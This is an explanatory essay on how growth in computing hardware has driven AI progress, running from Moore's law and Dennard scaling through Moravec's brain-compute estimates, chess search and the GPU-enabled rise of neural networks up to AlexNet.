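# How growth in computing hardware drives AI progress, and whether it makes the present period unusual

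## What Moore's law says and how computing power for AI is measured

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a lot of computation. Developers train a model, the program at the core of an AI system, by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. How much computation a developer can use for training depends on its price and on how much the developer spends. Engineers have made computation cheaper for sixty years, and since about 2012 AI developers have also spent far more on it. "Moore's law" properly refers to only one part of this growth, the increase in the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) that manufacturers fit on a chip, though people often use the phrase to explain all of it.

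### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he wrote the article behind Moore's law, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). The article is mainly about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its packaging over more of them, so each component gets cheaper. But a more crowded chip is also more likely to contain a defect, and past some point the spoiled chips cost more than the crowding saves. The cost per component is lowest at that point. Moore put the number of components there at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast, he had drawn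 a line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964.

Ten years later, the forecast had held up well. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices, which left less of the surface to wiring and insulation. Moore thought this last source was nearly exhausted, with at most another factor of four to come. Without it, he expected components per chip to double about every two years by the end of the decade.

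The two-year version became the standard one. Intel, which Moore co-founded, defines the law in its *Press Kit* as a doubling of transistors every two years with minimal rise in cost. Both this rate and the earlier one were extrapolations from what the industry had managed so far, not requirements of physics. The industry then turned them into a target. The Computer History Museum describes the forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies expected their engineers to keep up with it. Koomey (2026) shows in *What's next for computing?*, using processor data through 2025, that they no longer quite keep up.

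### Transistor counts are not speed

In everyday use, "Moore's law" means that computers keep getting faster and cheaper. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a study by an American scientific advisory body, traces how the term came to mean this. The change in meaning mattered little for decades, because the different measures improved together. In the 1980s and 1990s, individual processors became about 10,000 times faster without costing much more or drawing much more power.

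Around 2004, the clock rate of a single processor (the number of steps it takes each second) almost stopped rising, although manufacturers kept adding transistors at an exponential rate. Performance measured by clock rate had grown about 100-fold per decade until then. The National Research Council put later growth at about twofold per decade.

For AI, the most useful measure is price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, because what a fixed budget can train depends on it. Gains in price-performance can differ a good deal from gains in chip speed. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware and models, compared two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the recent GB300. The newer chip has roughly 200 times the performance but costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation.

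### Dennard scaling and the turn to parallel chips

More transistors once meant more speed because of a second regularity, now called Dennard scaling. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the effect of reducing every dimension of a transistor and its voltages by the same factor, κ. Each circuit then takes up 1/κ² of the area, switches κ times as fast and draws 1/κ² of the power. Because area and power fall by the same factor, a square millimetre of chip can hold more circuits and still give off the same amount of heat.

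The National Research Council gives 1.4 as a typical value of κ for one generation of chips. The arithmetic of a generation then runs as follows:

- The same area holds κ², or about 2, times as many transistors.
- Each transistor can switch κ, or 1.4, times as often.
- The energy of each switch falls by κ³, or about 2.7, because it is proportional to capacitance (which falls by κ) times the square of the voltage (which falls by κ²).

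Total power is the product of the three: κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1. A new chip could do almost three times the work of the old one on the same power and at about the same cost.

Leakage current limited how far supply voltage could fall as transistors shrank. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and each 0.1-volt cut in the threshold increases that leakage about tenfold. At the old thresholds of around 0.8 volts, the leakage was too small to matter. By the early 2000s it had become a noticeable part of a chip's power consumption, and voltages could not fall much further. In 1974, Dennard and colleagues had already listed the behaviour of a transistor below its threshold among the things that do not shrink as their scheme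 requires.

With the voltage constant, the energy of a switch falls only by a factor of κ per generation, so the calculation above becomes κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ², and power doubles each time. Designers had already raised clock rates faster than Dennard's rule allowed, and the biggest processors were close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council treats as the limit for air cooling. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock rates. Even that was not enough, since twice as many transistors at an unchanged clock rate would still draw 1.4 times the power.

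The remaining option was to use the new transistors for several simpler processors, or cores, instead of one very fast one. Fast single processors waste energy. If both were built with the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would run about 6 times as fast as its older i486 but draw 23 times the power, so it would use about 4 times the energy per instruction. Fast single processors also waste transistors, because doubling the number in one processor raised its performance by only about 50 percent. Two simple cores can do twice the work of one, as long as the work divides into parts that can run at the same time. Some researchers had argued for such chips since the mid-1990s, but the idea got little attention while single processors were still improving by more than 50 percent a year. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* dates the industry's change of strategy to 2004.

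Before this change, almost any program ran faster on the next year's processor with no effort from the programmer. Afterwards, the large gains went to programs that could split their work into many parallel pieces. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does far more simple calculations in parallel than an ordinary multicore processor. Engineers designed it to draw images, and it is now the main type of AI chip.

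### Units and conversions

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed as the number of these operations it does each second. In AI, "compute" means computation or the hardware that supplies it. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. Inference compute is the computation used to run the trained model, for instance to answer a question, and the total grows with every use.

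Take a hypothetical training run on 10,000 chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak, which is roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40 percent of their peak, a share known as utilisation. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run uses

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

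Epoch AI's record of training compute since 2010 begins with an image-recognition network from the University of Montreal, which took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to train. One of the 10,000 chips would do that much computation in under a second.

Numbers this far apart are easier to compare in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the two runs differ by eleven. Writers on AI state growth in three ways: as a factor per year, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude per year. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

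orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in years = log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g ≈ 0.30 ÷ log₁₀ g.

For fourfold yearly growth, log₁₀ 4 is 0.60, and 0.30 ÷ 0.60 gives a doubling time of half a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 2 years | 0.15 | 32× | Moore's 1975 forecast |
| 2× | 1 year | 0.30 | about 1,000× | Moore's 1965 forecast |
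| 2.83× | 8 months | 0.45 | about 33,000× | Spending in the worked example below |
| 4× | 6 months | 0.60 | about 1 million× | Training compute in the worked example below |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 10 billion× | |

Yearly figures tend to hide how widely the examples in the fifth column diverge over time. A growth factor of 4× a year is about three times a factor of 1.41×, but over ten years the first compounds to about a million and the second to about 32.

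### Spending times price-performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the link between money and computation formally: price-performance converts a developer's investment in dollars into a budget of operations. In its simplest form,

training compute (FLOP) = spending (dollars) × price-performance (FLOP per dollar).

Because the quantities multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too:

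growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance.

Spending here means the cost of the computation alone, without salaries. It rises when a developer uses more chips or runs the same chips for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs.

The identity also needs an assumption about utilisation, because price-performance figures are usually based on the peak speeds in a chip's specifications. If developers learned to use more of that peak speed, training compute would grow even with the same spending and chips. Epoch AI found utilisation figures for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, enough to explain roughly 7 percent of the growth in training compute. It is reasonable to hold utilisation fixed when the effect is this small and based on so few models.

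Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that price-performance doubles every two years, the pace Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance then grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, a year, so spending must grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.41, or about 2.8. In orders of magnitude, spending grows by 0.45 a year and price-performance by 0.15, so spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth in compute and better chips for one quarter. After ten years at these rates, a dollar would buy 32 times as much computing, and the cost of a training run would rise from $1 million to about $33 billion.

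Measured figures fit the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, gives yearly growth of 3.5 times for training costs and 1.49 times for chip performance per dollar. Multiplied together, these give growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the 5 times that the same page gives for the training compute of leading language models. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the training compute figure in 2020. Epoch AI likewise finds that most of the growth since 2010 came from increased spending.

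This division shows how growth in compute would change if one of the factors stopped growing. If the developers in the worked example froze their budgets while chips kept improving at the same rate, their training compute would double every two years instead of every six months. The division does not show what caused the growth, however. Developers may be willing to spend more because each dollar buys more than it used to, in which case better chips deserve credit for some of the growth attributed to budgets.

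## 1965–1997: Computing power is proposed as the limit on AI

During the first decades of Moore's law, few AI researchers thought they were short of computing power. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. His student Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision in the early 1970s, came to disagree because the laboratory's computer could not keep up with even simple vision tasks. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described his view as contrary to the orthodoxy of the time.

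### The essay of 1976

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated how far computers fell short of the human brain in processing power. He used the PDP-10 for comparison, a common computer in AI laboratories that carried out just under a million instructions a second. A well-written PDP-10 program took about 160 seconds to perform a simple visual operation, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings from each point, on an image of a million points. Moravec estimated that the human visual system has room for about 1,000 layers of neurons that each perform such an operation, and that it handles ten images a second, for a total of 10,000 operations a second. By this estimate, the PDP-10 was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of an image.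 For the whole brain, he estimated a gap of about a million, based on the number of neurons and how fast they can fire.

Moravec thought this gap distorted research. In his view, researchers knew crude methods that would solve most of their problems on a powerful enough machine, but they could not run them, so they looked for methods that needed less computing power and might not exist. He compared AI with early aviation, where a strong engine could get even a badly shaped aeroplane into the air, and its builders could then improve the wings by experiment.

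McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, thought that the ideas of the day might fail even with a billion times the computing power. He called the claim about known brute-force methods false and used Moravec's own arithmetic to argue against it. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force method for vision existed, he should have been able to demonstrate it on at least one image.

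This argument is strong when applied to running a finished program. It is weaker against the comparison with aviation, which concerns how researchers find the program in the first place. A researcher who waits two days for each image can test very few ideas. McCarthy himself conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

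Two decades later, Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI had stalled from 1960 to 1990 because the computers it ran on had not become faster. By his figures, general computer power grew about 100,000-fold over those thirty years, but the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) throughout.

As computing prices fell, AI researchers bought cheaper and more numerous machines instead of faster ones. In the 1970s, many users shared a 1-MIPS computer that cost around a million dollars. Research groups bought equally fast machines for $100,000 in the early 1980s, individual researchers had them for $10,000 by the middle of the decade, and by 1990 a low-end personal computer with the same speed cost $1,000. Spending per program fell about as fast as performance per dollar rose, so the computing power available to each program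 hardly changed.

These prices also show that the 1976 essay was far too optimistic about hardware. Moravec had estimated that the parts for a machine somewhat slower than a PDP-10 cost $1,000, and he expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within ten years. Fourteen years later, a machine of about the same speed still cost $1,000, although that price now covered a complete computer rather than just the parts.

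After 1990, the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were now driving across country. According to Moravec, a robot could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100 MIPS. At around 10 MIPS, the best programs for reading printed text used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs that learned the shapes from examples replaced them. Learning was a scale-dependent method, meaning that its advantage over rival methods grows with the amount of compute.

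The economist Robin Hanson questioned this evidence in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech precisely because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much knowledge a program contained. Faster progress in vision and speech therefore does not show that hardware also limited progress on those other problems.

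Hanson also asked whether, if speed was what mattered, the field should give supercomputers to a few researchers and dismiss the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have brain-scale machines in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million a year of computing each would have them in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error to make use of them. He also knew that a machine could run well below its nominal speed. In 1992 he had tried to run his robot program on a Connection Machine, a supercomputer with 4,096 small processors, but communication delays held it to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of the computer on his desk. By the end of the exchange, he held that computing power determined the pace of AI progress under the conditions of the time, but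 that in extreme cases something else would.

### Chess as a measured case

Chess programs escaped the shortage of computing power because computer companies valued the publicity and lent their fastest machines. Chess also had a numerical measure of progress in Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent. Progress was slower than some of AI's founders had hoped. According to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*, the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would beat him by 1978, and he won.

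A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and judges the positions that they lead to. One move by one player is a ply. With ten possible moves at each ply, there are 10,000 positions to judge after four plies and a million after six, in an example from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. More generally, with b moves per ply, a search to depth d covers N positions, where

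N = bᵈ, and therefore d = log N ÷ log b.

Each extra ply multiplies the work by the number of moves considered at each position, so depth grows only with the logarithm of computing power. If every ply also adds the same number of rating points, playing strength grows logarithmically too. Suppose a program discards enough bad moves to leave about six per ply, and each ply adds 200 points. Ten times the computing power then allows 1 ÷ log₁₀ 6, or about 1.3, extra plies, which add about 257 points, and gaining the next 257 points requires another tenfold increase.

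The formula does not include how much each extra ply improves play, so programmers measured it. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, who built a chess machine called Belle, made versions of it play each other with one searching a ply deeper. In 1982 he found an average gain of 246 rating points per ply, with no sign of a decline between three and eight plies. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collected this result and later ones for several programs, with the later results ranging from 195 to 232 points per ply. It also showed that these experiments were too small to be reliable, since most had only 16 to 80 games per match and at least 1,000 were needed.

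In his own experiment, Heinz had versions of the program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against each other. Searching seven plies instead of six added 169 rating points, but searching twelve instead of eleven added only 84. At the greater depth, the deeper-searching version still lost about 11 percent of its games, but it drew more and won fewer. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues described a similar decline in Othello and checkers in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997). At large depths, each further multiplication of computing power by the same factor may therefore add less playing strength.

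The designers of special-purpose chess machines worked in the range where each multiplication of speed still seemed to add the same amount of playing strength. One such machine, Belle, had circuits wired like a chessboard and could find every legal move in a position at once. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalled that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine of Belle's class ran a thousand times faster. That work began with Deep Thought and led to IBM's Deep Blue, which had 480 custom chips. Deep Blue's team expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 rating points. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add 600 points, roughly the gap between a master's rating of 2200 and the 2800 of Garry Kasparov, the world champion.

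Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996. In May 1997 he lost to an improved version, which won two games, lost one and drew three. It examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen plies.

Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern over a much longer period. In chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, and computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength. They found similar relationships outside games. In weather forecasting, for example, a tenfold increase improved three-day predictions by a third of a degree.

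The 88 percent figure probably overstates hardware's contribution. Programs improved during the same years as computers, and a correlation cannot cleanly separate the two effects. The same paper mentions an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, with far less computing power than Deep Blue.

Still, chess supports Moravec's argument in one important respect. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess by searching ahead, which gave programmers a way to turn more computing power into stronger play decades before they had enough of it. The AI researcher Richard Sutton later used chess as a leading example in his case for such methods. McCarthy complained that most of AI had no such method.

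### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's 1998 paper also contains his best-known estimate, of the computing power needed to match a human brain. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job.

- The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second.
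- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1 million × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina by volume. Matching it takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate because there is no independent evidence for that fraction. Also, if a better program could match Kasparov on a 1994 personal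 computer, then matching him doesn't require a fixed amount of computing power.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion; for example, it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds further uncertainty, because the brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, connections or energy use. Together, the retina-based estimates for the whole brain run from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations a second.

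Carlsmith put more weight on a count of the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, a computer would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed. These are estimates of what would be enough, so a design more efficient than the brain's could need less.

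Moravec turned his own estimates into dates, and he later listed how both had changed:

| Time of estimate | Operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 |

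The estimate rose a hundredfold, but the budget fell far more, from billions of dollars to $1,000. By 1998 Moravec thought that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, and that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. With the budget fixed at $1,000, computers could reach the estimated power only through better price-performance.

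As of 2026, Moravec's hardware date looks about right. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that an Nvidia V100 GPU, which cost about $10,000, could do up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If price-performance doubles every two years, the same speed would cost $1,000 by about 2027. This comparison makes the forecast look somewhat better than it should, since GPUs reach such speeds only on highly parallel arithmetic and Moravec was counting the instructions of general-purpose computers. The date also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude, or about 27 years of progress at the same rate.

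Moravec was wrong about spending. In 1998 he told another commentator that a serious attempt would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people expected it to pay off. Developers have since raised their budgets steeply instead of waiting for a $1,000 machine.

### Hardware without software

A computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right program. Włodzisław Duch, who also commented on the 1998 paper, called speed just one necessary condition. He recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second but achieved little. In his view, researchers still had to work out how to represent complex knowledge and give machines common sense, and faster chips would solve neither problem.

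One of Moravec's answers was the size of the shortfall. A mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a human's, and nobody expects a mouse to have human intelligence, yet AI researchers had worked with computers that fell short by a factor of a hundred million. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, he conceded that hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning but called the same idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. These arguments make a good case that a lack of computing power was enough to hold AI back, but they do not show that AI would succeed once it had enough.

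His argument from evolution addresses that gap more directly. Evolution produced intelligence through small steps, each useful in itself, and he estimated that it took at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments. Engineers could follow a similar path by trial and error, looking at the biological answers along the way. But they would then have to search for the program, and Moravec's 100 million MIPS covers only running it once someone has found it.

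Carlsmith restated the objection for modern AI, where developers need hardware to train a system as well as to run it. His full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), describes an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. A machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 11,000 years for the hypothetical training run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier. Forecasters in the 2020s therefore used brain estimates mainly to help estimate how much computation training would require.

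However, training also weakens the objection, because it uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. A shortage of software is then partly due to a shortage of computing power.

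## 1989–2012: Neural networks wait for suitable hardware

Neural networks are a useful test of how much hardware determines which AI methods succeed, because the basic method existed for decades before it prevailed over others. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total. By the late 1980s, researchers could train several layers of units with backpropagation. This procedure calculates how a change in each weight would affect the network's error, so that a program can adjust all the weights to reduce that error. But most computer vision researchers preferred hand-designed methods until 2012.

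### A network from 1989, rebuilt in 2022

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read digits from American postcodes. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image, so it needs relatively few weights, in this case 9,760. Training took three days on a Sun workstation and went through 7,291 small images 23 times. The network then misread 5 percent of the test digits. The same team's *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989) reports an error of 1 percent when the network was allowed to leave about 9 percent of the digits unclassified.

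In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original. He believed the original images were lost, so he used digits from MNIST, a larger collection, and shrank them to the same size as the originals. He then added techniques developed in the 33 years since, keeping the network the same size, and separately tried more training images.

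| Version | Training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern error measure and weight-adjustment rule | 7,291 | 72 |
| The same, plus slightly shifted copies of the images | 7,291 | 43 |
| The same, plus dropout and a simpler type of unit | 7,291 | 32 |
| Methods of 1989, more images | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the modern techniques, more images | 50,000 | 24 |

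Modern techniques alone removed about 60 percent of the mistakes, and more images alone removed about a third. After that, further ideas barely helped. Karpathy concluded that more gains would probably require a larger network, which needs more computation, and research on how to train it. Some of the best-known later inventions matter only in networks far larger than this one.

These results probably understate the role of hardware, because Karpathy already knew which ideas to try. His techniques also made training take almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days per run on the 1989 workstation. A researcher looking for these techniques by trial and error could have done about 30 such runs a year on that machine, while Karpathy's laptop could do 30 in about three hours.

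### Why neural networks suit GPUs

In the simplest kind of layer, every unit receives every input. If x is the list of inputs and W is the table, or matrix, of weights, the layer computes

y = f(Wx),

where f is a simple function applied to each total. A program can also process a batch of examples together by placing their inputs side by side in a matrix X, and the main work is then the matrix multiplication WX. Each entry of the result is a separate sum, so thousands of processors can work on different entries without waiting for one another.

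Multiplying large matrices can also let a chip spend most of its time calculating instead of waiting for data from memory. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, counting the result. The chip therefore does about 2n/3 operations for each number, which is about 7 when n is 10 and 667 when n is 1,000.

An ordinary processor, or CPU, devotes much of its area to storing recently used data and scheduling instructions. A GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic, so it is fast on large, regular calculations but runs fewer kinds of programs well.

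Training the 1989 network took roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in total, which an H100 could in theory do in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But when Karpathy tried an A100, the H100's predecessor, it was slower than his laptop, most likely because the network was tiny and the program processed only one image at a time.

### From programmable GPUs to AlexNet

Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a GPU for anything other than graphics had to express the computation as graphics operations. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) says that a few groups had run neural networks this way, with modest speed-ups. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write for its GPUs in a language similar to C. Many people had been sceptical when Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning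 boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) measured how much GPUs sped up the training of neural networks. They trained networks on unlabelled images and compared an Nvidia GTX 280, a GPU with 240 cores, with a dual-core CPU running highly optimised software. The GPU was 13 times as fast for a layer with 0.6 million weights and 73 times as fast for one with 45 million, processing a million examples in 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. Comparable published networks had fewer than 4 million weights.

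The speed-up depended heavily on the form of the calculation. When the researchers divided the image into patches, which replaced a few large matrices with many small ones, the GPU was only about 10 times as fast as the CPU. They also redesigned sparse coding, a different learning method, to run in parallel, which made it 5 to 15 times as fast. The same chip therefore changed the relative speed of different methods, and large networks gained the most.

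Cireşan and colleagues then used the same model of GPU to test whether older methods had simply lacked computing power. Researchers had been using increasingly elaborate methods on MNIST, but Cireşan's group trained plain networks with ordinary backpropagation. The GPU ran the main calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU. Across four networks of similar design, the error on MNIST's 10,000 test digits fell from 0.49 percent with 1.3 million weights to 0.35 percent with 12.1 million. The largest network took 114.5 hours to train, so it would have needed about six months on a CPU.

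The previous record was 0.39 percent, only four more mistakes, so the result is stronger evidence that a simple method could match elaborate ones than that it could beat them. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that hardware progress might matter more than progress in algorithms. But their method also relied on stretching and rotating the training images before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Earlier researchers had developed this technique, which substituted additional computation for additional data.

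The larger breakthrough came in classifying photographs. ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labelled images, and its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now called AlexNet, which had 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 GPUs. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven such networks. Allowed five guesses per image, it missed the correct label on 15.3 percent of images, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. A single network missed 18.2 percent.

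Memory and training time limited the size of the network. Each GPU had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers split the network across two. The larger network this allowed had an error rate 1.2 percentage points lower than a smaller version on one GPU. All the experiments suggested that the researchers could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

### The hardware lottery

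Hooker (2020) generalized from this history in *The Hardware Lottery*. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can also look like a failure because nobody has a suitable machine for it.

Hooker's main example is what she calls the lost decades of neural networks. By her account, most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but neural networks took three decades to gain wide acceptance. CPUs were poorly suited to large matrix multiplications because data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. In the early 1980s, some researchers had already pointed out the need for parallel hardware. Parallel machines existed, including the Connection Machine and those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, but Hooker argues that their designers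 favoured programs in Lisp and Prolog, the main languages of symbolic AI, which reasoned with explicit rules and dominated the field at the time.

Engineers also built chips specifically for neural networks around 1990. Hooker attributes the chips' failure to the cost of custom hardware and the lack of a consumer market. Ordinary processors were also improving so fast that a specialised chip soon lost its advantage. If CPUs become 50 percent faster each year, they catch up with a chip ten times their speed in less than six years, and designing a new chip takes two or three years. GPUs avoided the problems of cost and market because video game players paid for their development. After Dennard scaling ended, CPUs also improved too slowly to catch up with GPUs.

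GPUs mainly made large networks cheaper to train. Hooker compares a 2012 Google system, which learned to recognise cats using 16,000 CPU cores, with one that did the same task a year later using two CPU cores and four GPUs. A rich company could train a large network on unsuitable hardware, but few researchers could afford to do that for an unpopular method.

Hooker's argument is weaker on software. She writes that neural networks were cumbersome to program in Lisp and that good software for them began to appear only in the 2000s. But LeCun's team built its 1989 digit reader in Lisp, using a neural network simulator that LeCun and Léon Bottou had written.

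### Were data and techniques just as important?

Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much of the credit to data. In a 2017 reprint of their paper, they called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient", although they wrote that the networks of the 1980s had also needed "hugely more computation". Earlier collections of labelled images typically held tens of thousands of pictures. A network with 60 million weights could largely memorise a set that small and then do badly on new images, a problem known as overfitting.

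The ImageNet contest helps separate data from the other causes because all entrants received the same training images. On the images from the 2010 contest, the best error rate of other methods had fallen only from 28.2 to 25.7 percent by 2012, while AlexNet reached 17.0 percent. In the 2012 contest, two of the seven networks in the winning entry had also trained on the full ImageNet collection. But averaging the predictions of five networks without that extra data gave an error of 16.4 percent, almost 10 points below the runner-up. More data therefore can't explain the gap by itself, although AlexNet could hardly have worked without a large training set.

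Better techniques mattered too, and some sped up training as faster hardware would. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a simpler type of unit. In a test on a smaller dataset, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with traditional units. If computing power doubles every two years, a sixfold speedup equals about five years of hardware progress. Dropout, which switches off half the units in a layer at random during training, prevented much of the overfitting but roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

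Large datasets were also useful only with enough computation to train on them. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million images about 90 times. Counting repeats, it processed more than 600 times as many examples as the 1989 network, and each example took far more arithmetic. CUDA, ImageNet and dropout all appeared between 2007 and 2012, so it is impossible to tell from the history alone how much each contributed.

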